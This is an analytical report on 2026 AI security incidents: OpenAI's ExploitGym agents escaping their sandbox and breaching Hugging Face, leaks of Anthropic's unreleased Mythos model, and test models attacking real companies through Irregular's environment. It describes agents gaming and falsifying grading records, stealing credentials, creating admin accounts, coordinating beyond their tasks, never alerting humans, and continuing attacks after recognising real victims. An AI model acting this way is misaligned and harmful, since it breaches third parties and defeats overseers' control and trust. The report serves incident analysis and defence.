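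An alert about unusual activity in the service's accounts reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC that day. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. Much of the damage inside OpenAI happened between those times. At 14:43 agents stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of a host machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. At 17:34 an agent finally solved its assigned hacking task in the way the benchmark intended.

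The connection with Hugging Face came out almost by accident on July 20. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. Its investigators had also found the network address of OpenAI's service. Without this exchange, OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to learn what its models had done. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on July 21.

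The first stops came on July 19, 22 days after the June 27 alert. OpenAI rebuilt the service and paused some tests in between, but this was still the more harmful of the two delays. If OpenAI had stopped the run in June and worked out why agents were exchanging messages, it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A faster response on July 19 would have protected OpenAI's own secrets but would not have helped Hugging Face, which had ended the attack six days earlier.

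### Shutting the models down

The first containment steps took hours, while locking up the models took more than a week.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC |
| July 20 | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and ended six workloads they had started |
| July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and at first denied outbound access to every workload in the research container environment |
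| July 23 | Had reports that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and locked the weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Found a further checkpoint from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down |

On July 29, six days after staff had reported the whole model family shut down, another saved version turned up. A large laboratory may keep many checkpoints of a model for different experiments, and an order to stop "the model" won't stop a copy that nobody has listed. OpenAI has since moved the checkpoints it knows of to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and begun changing the encryption keys.

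Responders also had to assume that the agents could have left themselves a way back in, so they rebuilt the compromised cluster, its database and its storage from scratch, and removed the shared service from the research environment. Revoking passwords would not have been enough, because on July 19 the agents had used an old signing key to issue themselves new passwords.

### The new isolation

OpenAI designed its repairs assuming that agents will break into some part of the research environment. High-risk code must now run inside a sandbox built on a virtual machine. Containers share their host's operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, so a single kernel flaw can expose the host and everything else on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent must break through one more barrier to reach the host.

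The virtual machine sits inside two separate layers of network control, one belonging to the sandbox and the other to the cluster it runs on. Each limits what the agent can contact, both inside and outside OpenAI. The company has designed the cluster's controls so that a compromised workload cannot change its own network rules or open a new way out. If an agent takes over its sandbox, including the sandbox's network controls, the cluster's controls should still hold.

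For the third repair, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, so that none offers an easier way round the barriers. This is the most important of the three repairs, given how the agents got out. On July 9 an agent already controlled the virtual machine around its container, and the network controls still blocked it from connecting directly. Stronger versions of those two defences would have made little difference as long as the agent could use the shared service to fetch things.

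OpenAI still lets certain high-risk workloads use a shared service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and it lets other research workloads fetch live pages case by case. Agents used that web service in May to build their relay on Hugging Face, so it will need as much attention as the package service did. The isolated network that Thiergart and colleagues propose would remove live access altogether, but it would be considerably less convenient.

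OpenAI is also adding sensors on host machines, tripwires that no legitimate workload should touch, and regular attacks by its own models to find weaknesses first. It is extending the automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI calculates that the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI made the calculation knowing what to look for. A person also received an alert on June 27, but the run continued, which is presumably why the company has paired the monitor with new escalation rules and 30-minute limits.

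### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and they think the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym would grade them. The initial accounts had focused on the answers. In its July 21 disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described models going to extreme lengths to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and Hugging Face inferred the same from its logs.

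Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit calculated flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have cheated without the answers or the break-in at Hugging Face.

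The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. The investigators had an AI sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Around 60% mainly wanted to understand the grader, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Still, the agents already had the answers, so a laboratory that accepted the first explanation without question might hide the answer keys and wrongly consider the problem solved.

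### How they worked together

Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the earlier activity went into swapping the target program for an easier one, falsifying transcripts, and interfering with the grader. One agent took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and began assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also claimed ownership of shared files, asked each other to hold off on risky changes, and eventually signed important messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation.

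Some of this coordination was clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's work, spread false theories about why their machines kept restarting, and in one case allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. But the group could run experiments that no single agent could have. To learn what the grader did after a submission, for example, an agent had to submit its own task, which ended its run, and leave behind a program that reported back to the board. For these experiments, agents recruited others that had little working time left, and sometimes pressed reluctant ones to go ahead.

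This helps explain how quickly the attack grew. After an agent posted a working way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others dropped their projects and joined. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board by then took part.

Many of them noted in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. Some of those agents had noted that they had no obvious way to alert anyone. Giving test agents a channel for reporting other agents would take very little effort, although this episode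 gives little reason to expect that many would use it.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and accepting the agents' accounts too readily, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The broad numbers are probably sound because the investigators could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them, but their account of the agents' motives deserves more caution.

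### The unsolvable tasks

According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the 198 are probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That would be more than 198 tasks, so either the estimate is too high or models have passed some of the impossible tasks in unintended ways.

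An agent with an impossible task and a large budget could do nothing useful except look for a way round the task. OpenAI found that agents which spent longer reasoning were also more likely to end up on the message board. Removing the broken tasks would presumably have prevented much of the trouble, but this defence is unreliable because nobody can be sure in advance that every task in a large benchmark is solvable. It might be more practical to tell agents that they may report a task as impossible and stop without penalty.

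The tasks also don't explain why the agents reacted as they did, so OpenAI looked back at the research model's training. It found that cheating and probing of the surrounding infrastructure had both increased over the training runs, and that the model had sometimes been rewarded for them. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had excessive privileges, took full control of the machine and changed the time directly. The training process counted this as a success.

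Similarly, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during training, but more serious cases, such as passing on data the other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects this grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. By July the model had learned that unusual approaches often worked and that other agents might be available to help. The test then gave many copies of it problems they couldn't solve.

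### Where the accounts differ

The most important factual disagreement is whether the agents managed to falsify their own records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually doing something else. All the examples they found were small tests, and they saw no agent successfully delete an earlier entry. Both statements might be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI meant only that nobody altered the logs afterwards. Wijk and colleagues published before seeing OpenAI's report, so they could not address the difference. Someone should address it, because OpenAI's new monitoring depends on those records being accurate.

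OpenAI also calls the episode "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own chronology makes that hard to accept. Agents set up a message board in May and another within days of the rebuild in July, and on July 19 a separate model continued from where the first had stopped. Both training and the benchmark included impossible tasks, and OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence. The scale of the attack was new, but most of its elements had been present in OpenAI's research environment for two months. The investigators could not determine whether it was part of a wider pattern, because OpenAI's terms of access excluded that question.

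OpenAI's description of its own part changed somewhat. On July 21 it referred to a "pre-release model", and a week later it said this was a research prototype it had never planned to release. The first disclosure also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack on its systems nearly a week earlier.

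Schneier, a security writer, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the main American law against computer intrusion. He compared the incident with the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released as an experiment in 1988 and that disabled a good part of the early internet. The student was convicted, but one reader of Schneier's blog replied that prosecutors could prove intent in that case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the law was not written for. Schneier also suggested, plausibly, that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

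Outside researchers are less confident than OpenAI that engineering can solve the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports their view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal opinion that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last one. OpenAI partly agrees, since it also plans to change how it trains its models. It reports preliminary experiments suggesting that its normal product instructions and tools can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

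Better security would very likely have stopped this attack. A shared credential, accounts with too many privileges and a run that nobody stopped are familiar failings, and OpenAI could have corrected all of them in June. But the agents also needed only weeks to find several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. A laboratory that has fixed the familiar failings will still have software with unknown flaws, and its next model will probably be better at finding them.

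## Reporters find an unreleased model: Anthropic's exposed drafts, March 2026

In March 2026, Fortune, an American business magazine, learned of an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, from a draft announcement. Anthropic had stored the draft in the system behind its public website, where anyone who knew how to request it could read it. No one exploited a software flaw to find it, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit several to get out of their sandbox.

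Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the system holding the text, images and PDFs for Anthropic's site made every file that staff uploaded public unless someone marked it private. Anyone could get a file without a password, even if no page on the site used it. Close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published were open. Most seem to have been old banners, logos and other leftovers from blog posts.

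When files are public by default, staff have to remember to change the setting on every confidential one. If they remembered for 99 files out of 100, a store of 3,000 confidential files would still have about 30 open to the public. If files were private by default, forgetting the setting would only stop a page from appearing, and somebody would soon notice and fix it.

### From discovery to publication

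A developer's post, iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, dates the draft to March 13, so it may have been readable for 13 days before Fortune contacted Anthropic on March 26. Accounts differ on who found it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, wrote that two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had separately located and reviewed the documents. She mentioned asking only Pauwels to assess them. The business publication Quartz reported that Nolan found the data herself and both men checked it at Fortune's request. Someone using the name M1Astra also archived a copy.

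Fortune had to establish that the files were genuine and that the model existed. Pauwels reviewed the store and counted the files. The draft had headings and a publication date, like a web page ready for launch, which suggested a real product plan. But companies can write announcements for products they later abandon. Only Anthropic could confirm whether it had built this model.

Fortune's message to Anthropic was therefore both a request for comment and a security warning. Anthropic closed the store to the public and confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers. Fortune published its two stories at 10:25 and 10:27 p.m. Eastern time that night.

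The first repair was incomplete because the system kept earlier versions of each document. The developer behind the iter.ca post could still read the Mythos draft after Anthropic had apparently deleted it. The developer emailed the company at 10 that evening, got a reply nine minutes later and found the problem fixed the next morning. The old versions may still have been readable when Fortune's stories appeared. A company in this position should check from outside, without logging in, that older versions and stored copies are also gone.

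### What the files gave away

In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Mythos, its most powerful model so far. The model belonged to a new tier called Capybara, larger and more expensive than Opus, previously the top tier. It scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic considered it "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and worried about what attackers could do with such models. The company planned to give early access to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own software.

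Other files described a private retreat for European chief executives that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to attend at an English country house. The title of one image referred to an employee's parental leave.

Anthropic said the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Nothing in Fortune's reporting contradicts this. No model weights leaked, and nobody could use the draft to run the model.

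Protecting the weights could not have kept the model's existence secret, because people in many other places knew about it. They included the staff who wrote the announcement, those who planned the retreat where guests would try unreleased features, and the early customers testing the model. To keep that secret, a laboratory would have to track every place where the model's name appears, including website drafts and invitations. It would be simpler to write the announcement late and keep it off any system connected to the public site. Anthropic's draft contained both the model's code name and its real name, and a code name helps only if the two are never written together.

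Other companies have made similar mistakes. In 2018, Apple exposed the names of new iPhones through a file on its website hours before the launch. Nolan pointed out that such material is now easier to find because AI coding tools, including Anthropic's own, can search large collections of public files automatically.

### The source code, five days later

On March 31 Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, by mistake. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a routine update, uploaded to a public registry from which developers download software, contained the original code as well as the finished program. The code ran to about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026) reported that someone had accidentally included a debugging file. The code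 revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance. Anthropic had leaked an early version of the same tool's code in February 2025.

A security researcher found the file and posted a download link. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that users had made tens of thousands of copies before Anthropic's takedown notices had any effect.

Anthropic again lost no weights, and it said no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. The code belonged to the tool's harness, the software that connects a model to other programs and contains many of the rules the model works under. Paz thought details of Anthropic's internal systems might help skilled attackers get round its safeguards. He also found further evidence in the code of Capybara, a name outsiders would not have recognised a week earlier, and expected the company to sell a fast and a slow version of it.

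Fortune considered the second leak potentially more damaging than the first, and this seems right. Competitors learned from the drafts that a better model was coming, but with the code they could see how part of a successful product worked. The code may also have helped people who wanted to misuse that product.

Anthropic blamed human error both times. It attributed the exposed drafts to an outside supplier's publishing tool and described them as "early drafts of content considered for publication". It said its own AI tools had played no part. Anthropic called the code leak a packaging problem rather than a security breach and promised measures to prevent another.

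These statements appear accurate, since nobody had broken in. The first somewhat understated the exposure, though, because one of the drafts described a finished model with unprecedented cybersecurity risks. "Human error" also doesn't explain why one mistake was enough to publish confidential material in both cases. Paz compared the checks he would expect before a release to a vault that needs several keys. He suspected that someone had bypassed the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this, and Fortune added the denial to its article. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards were in use and still failed to stop the release of half a million lines of code.

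### People who talk

Reporters also learn about restricted systems from people inside the laboratories. On June 24, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at a question-and-answer session that the company's next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had requested it. The Information, a technology publication, had reported this by the next day, citing two people familiar with the matter. It also quoted a memo that Altman had sent to staff that same day.

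Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) followed within hours, citing its own source. One person may have spoken to both outlets, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The memo was better evidence because OpenAI could easily have disputed its wording.

Technical controls do little to prevent this kind of leak, because everyone at Altman's session was allowed to be there and the staff needed to know how their product would launch. OpenAI has dismissed employees over sensitive information, but a dismissal comes after the leak.

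Giving early customers access to an unreleased model further increases the number of people who can use it. In April, after reports of unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, the security chief of another company told Fortune (2026) that a leak had been nearly inevitable. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but he estimated that thousands of people at those companies could probably access it.

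Some revelations that look like leaks are deliberate. In August, OpenAI first disclosed to a reporter that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company chose the timing and could announce stricter security at the same time.

It had less control on September 1, when The Information reported a design choice in Astra that OpenAI had not announced. Part of the model passes its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times without producing text in between (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). This saves computing power but leaves less reasoning that people or monitoring software can read and check. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had relied on such reasoning to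 work out what the agents were doing.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, countered that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. TNW (2026) quoted him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* pointed out that when OpenAI released the model that Thursday, its own safety document recorded a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning. An OpenAI researcher attributed the decrease to the model's greater intelligence rather than its new design. The Information had therefore identified a real problem but may have been wrong about its cause.

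### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned October launch. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, wrote that researchers had raised concerns during internal tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

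OpenAI confirmed the decision to other media that evening, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Its annual developer conference was the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), so the company would have found it hard to avoid questions about the missing model.

A named executive gave the Journal the test results in an interview. The paper may have first heard about the cancellation from someone inside OpenAI and then approached the company, or OpenAI may have offered the story. A company that knows a story is coming often does better to explain its decision itself than to leave that to anonymous staff.

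Reporters had already revealed a cancelled OpenAI model in October 2023, when The Information reported that the company had abandoned Arrakis by the middle of that year. Fortune (2023) noted that Arrakis was supposed to make ChatGPT cheaper to run and had reportedly fallen short of expectations. A product failure of that kind is largely the company's own business.

GPT-6.1 Astra is different because its release was cancelled, and a cancelled model can still be dangerous to keep. The research model behind most of the July attack broke into another company's servers, even though it was a prototype that OpenAI said it had never planned to release. When a laboratory shelves a model for deceiving users and exceeding its permissions, outsiders have good reason to ask whether staff still run it, and under what restrictions.

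### When early publication does harm

Anthropic had a reasonable case for choosing when to announce Mythos. It wanted to give defenders a head start, and early publicity could encourage attackers to prepare or to look for a way in. But the drafts gave attackers no tool, and much of their content was a warning that Anthropic intended to publish anyway. The company also had commercial reasons to control the news. *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026) mentioned that it was considering a stock market listing later in the year. Anthropic's wish for a tidy launch is understandable, but it gives a newspaper little reason to hold back a true story.

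The case for secrecy is much stronger when publication would reveal a method. On December 3 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relayed the story, which cited people familiar with the matter. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings. The public can debate such a request without knowing how to attack a cipher. The reporting also gave readers more than the rumours already circulating online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA. Faisal noted that RSA-2048, a widely used version, remained unbroken.

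The public gains more from a leak when it would not otherwise have learned the information. Anthropic began sharing Mythos with selected partners in April, so Fortune's readers heard about it perhaps a few weeks early. A model that never launches may get no public safety document, so the Journal's story could have been the only way to learn why OpenAI had stopped. Reporting is most useful in cases like OpenAI's, where a laboratory has found a problem and has no product announcement that would force it to say so.

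If reporters write alarming headlines about every cancelled release, managers may prefer tests that find fewer problems. The Journal's article only modestly supports this worry, since it presented the decision as a rare example of a developer giving up a release for safety. Pachocki's concern about Astra's design is more serious, because rivals who believed that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning might do the same. But OpenAI could have reduced that risk by publishing the details itself, and Pachocki promised only to share more later.

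A news story is also a poor substitute for an inspection because the reporter usually can't run the model or examine its logs. An employee with evidence of danger may need the legal protection that proper whistleblowing channels can offer.

### What a company can ask of a reporter

When a reporter already has a company's secret, the company can still make useful requests, though the reporter may refuse them. The most urgent is to hold the story until the company has closed the hole, since the story may reveal where to look. Anthropic had closed the store to ordinary searches by the time Fortune published. The company can also ask the reporter to leave out technical details that would let others repeat the access. Fortune explained the faulty default but did not publish instructions. Another useful request is to protect junior staff who appear in the files by chance. The company should also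 find out whether the material includes working credentials, because it can cancel those within minutes.

It can also ask for corrections, preferably with evidence. Fortune's update to the Claude Code story included both Paz's account and Anthropic's denial, so readers could judge between the two.

A company should not expect a reporter to name a source, let the press office approve the text, or drop an accurate story because it is embarrassing. It also should not deny what the documents show, because the reporter may have more of them and a false denial would become a second story. Asking for the files back achieves little if other people have copies, as they did in both of Anthropic's leaks.

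The company can still reverse some of the damage at that point. It can replace credentials, warn its early customers, bring the announcement forward and, at some expense, change product features that competitors have seen. Takedown notices may remove copies from the larger websites, but not from the computers of people who downloaded them. Anthropic deleted the draft from its server and kept the name Mythos when it began sharing the model in April.

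## Restricted models in contractors' hands: the Mythos Preview access and the Irregular tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, twelve days after Fortune revealed that the model existed. The company limited access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon and Cisco, so that they could strengthen their own software first. Mozilla soon reported that the model had helped it find and fix 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser.

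A private chat group that was not on Anthropic's list gained access to Mythos Preview the same day. Its members met in a Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg reported the access two weeks later, on April 21, after one of the members disclosed it. According to The Next Web, the group proved its claim to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

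### A login, a guess and an older leak

The group needed a valid login and the model's location. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had a legitimate login, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. That login got the group into an environment that an outside vendor used for its work with Anthropic.

The group guessed the model's location. A company that hosts many models usually names and places them according to a pattern so that its engineers can find them, and an outsider who knows the pattern can often work out where the next one will be. Hackers had already exposed some of Anthropic's past practices by taking data from another supplier, Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group based its guess on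 that data.

Any one of these alone would have been fairly harmless. Contractors need logins to do their jobs. A model's location is useless to someone who can't log in, and nobody has reported that the Mercor data included a key to Mythos. The combination probably worked because the system checked that the login was valid but did not check closely enough that it covered this particular model. This is an inference, since Bloomberg described the method only vaguely. Gizmodo quoted Bloomberg's reference to "commonly used internet sleuthing tools" and little else.

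If the inference is right, laboratories should grant permission for each model separately, so that a contractor who finds the right address is still refused access. Unpredictable addresses would be a useful extra obstacle. A laboratory should also respond to a theft from a supplier as it would to a theft from itself, by changing any conventions the thief could have learned, although this is tedious and will annoy the engineers who rely on them. Monitoring for logins that use models they aren't assigned would also help, because the group used Mythos regularly, and two weeks of regular use should be easier to notice than a single visit.

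Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. The group said it had avoided cyberattacks and kept to harmless tasks. This is the group's own account, which Anthropic could presumably confirm or refute from its records of the prompts.

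This may be the same episode as the data-labelling workers' key to Mythos Preview. The dates fit, because Anthropic said the model had been reachable for two weeks, which matches April 7 to April 21. A reporter's request for comment could also have been the tip that alerted the company. In that case, Anthropic had already shut the group out by April 23, when Quiroz-Gutierrez repeated the outdated claim that it still had access. But Bloomberg described a chat group with only one contractor in it, so these could be two separate failures in the same month.

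### How 40 organisations become thousands of people

A company that joins a programme like this one has to give model access to the security engineers who look for flaws, the developers who fix them and the administrators who run the accounts, and some of these people may be contractors. If each of the 40 organisations admitted 50 people, 2,000 people would have access. David Lindner of the security firm Contrast Security, whose estimate of thousands of users was cited earlier, also said that the risk grew with every member Anthropic admitted to "this elite group".

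A small calculation gives an idea of how fast it grows. Suppose each person has the same chance, *p*, of leaking access during the months when the model is restricted. The chance that a given person does not leak is 1 − *p*. If people leak independently of one another, the chance that none of *n* people leaks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and therefore:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

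The values of *p* below are invented.

| People with access | If 1 in 10,000 leaks | If 1 in 1,000 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% |

With one trustworthy person at each organisation, the restriction would very likely hold. With 50 equally trustworthy people at each, it becomes doubtful. The last row is roughly the number of vendor workers who could use Anthropic's models through its feedback platforms in the year to April 2026. Most of them presumably had no permission to use Mythos, but the Discord group got in through a contractor and not, as far as anyone has reported, through any of the 40 organisations. A laboratory that counts only its approved customers therefore underestimates *n*.

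Leaks tend to come in clusters because colleagues share a login system and a manager. For the same *p*, this makes at least one leak somewhat less likely than the formula gives. But a group that hunts for unreleased models will look for the most careless people on the list, which raises *p* for those people. The formula is still useful for rough estimates. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a laboratory that wanted to keep the risk of any leak below 1% could admit about 100 people.

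Lindner concluded that if a "random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and Anthropic's statement neither supports his claim nor rules it out. But a state would be more patient than a chat group and would not want to demonstrate its access to Bloomberg, so the absence of other reports is only weak evidence that China did not get in.

The restriction also kept out people who might have used the model well. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) makes this complaint in its title, referring to the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The restriction still had some value, since the group was small and apparently did no damage, while a general release would have made the model available to any criminal who could pay for it. But Anthropic got only part of the protection it wanted, with all the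 drawbacks of limiting access.

### The tests at Irregular

Models got out of a supplier's environment at Irregular, whereas the Mythos Preview case involved people getting into one. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. Laboratories hire it to evaluate how good their unreleased models are at hacking. EDRM (2026) noted that it raised $80 million in September 2025, at a reported valuation of $450 million, and that its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

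According to Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a round of tests involves at least thousands of simulations on the model that the laboratory wants to release, and usually on older models for comparison. The client typically expects results in 48 to 72 hours. In one scenario it describes, the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data in a production database. Irregular invented the company's name and gave the model that name and the internal addresses of the simulated target.

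The simulated company's invented name turned out to match a real website. This mattered because the test environment had internet access, although the models had been told it did not. In most runs, the models stayed with the simulated company. In a few, often after hundreds of steps, they searched for the company on the internet and found the real website, which had weak security.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

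A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public site where programmers download code. Early in the run, it had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. The package was up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure.

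The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the intended one, and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the most recent model was the one that stopped, but acknowledged that three unplanned incidents in three different scenarios were too few to establish a trend. On July 30 it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August 31 it also cited motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems. The later description is better, because an open network path explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it kept going once it knew the company was real.

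### Four companies and seven weeks

Anthropic discovered the problem only because OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to look. On July 23 it began searching its records and stopped all its cyber evaluations, and the next day it found the three incidents. On July 27 it told Irregular and tried to tell the three victims. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

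Irregular then told its other clients. A spokesperson later said that "all relevant labs" had heard by late July, and OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on July 29. The public learned the details gradually.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it disclosed about Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three incidents, in six runs, affecting three organisations |
| August 4 | OpenAI | A model exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name |
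| August 5 | Meta | A model broke into another organisation |
| September 9 | Anthropic | A fourth incident, from January |
| September 18 | Google | Gemini models had got into three companies' systems in May |

OpenAI's post described a basic vulnerability in a site and said the model also found and used credentials for it. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI combined this with a disclosure about tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where evaluators had deliberately given the models internet access.

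Meta announced the breach in a statement to the press, blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). The model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, much as in the earlier cases, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) added that the victim had the same name as the fictional target.

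Google said nothing publicly about the incidents until the Wall Street Journal had the story. In two of Google's three cases, Gemini found working credentials in public software repositories, and in the third it guessed a password. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the models stopped as soon as they identified the companies as real.

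Adkins told reporters that Google had stayed silent because "the model acted appropriately". *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Gemini had apparently taken no information once it recognised the mistake. Gemini does seem to have behaved better than Opus 4.7, but it had already entered three companies' systems by then, and the fact that it stopped doesn't show that its containment held. If companies could stay silent whenever a model behaved well afterwards, the public would hear only about the models that behaved worst, and nobody could tell how often testing environments fail.

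### What nobody could add up

Even if each of these disclosures was accurate, together they do not establish how many organisations the models broke into. The companies' counts add up to nine (four for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta), but the number of different victims is probably lower. Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the real website with the matching name, and that this incident involved several of its customers. Models from two or more of these developers may therefore have broken into the same small company, with each developer describing its own model's break-in as a separate event.

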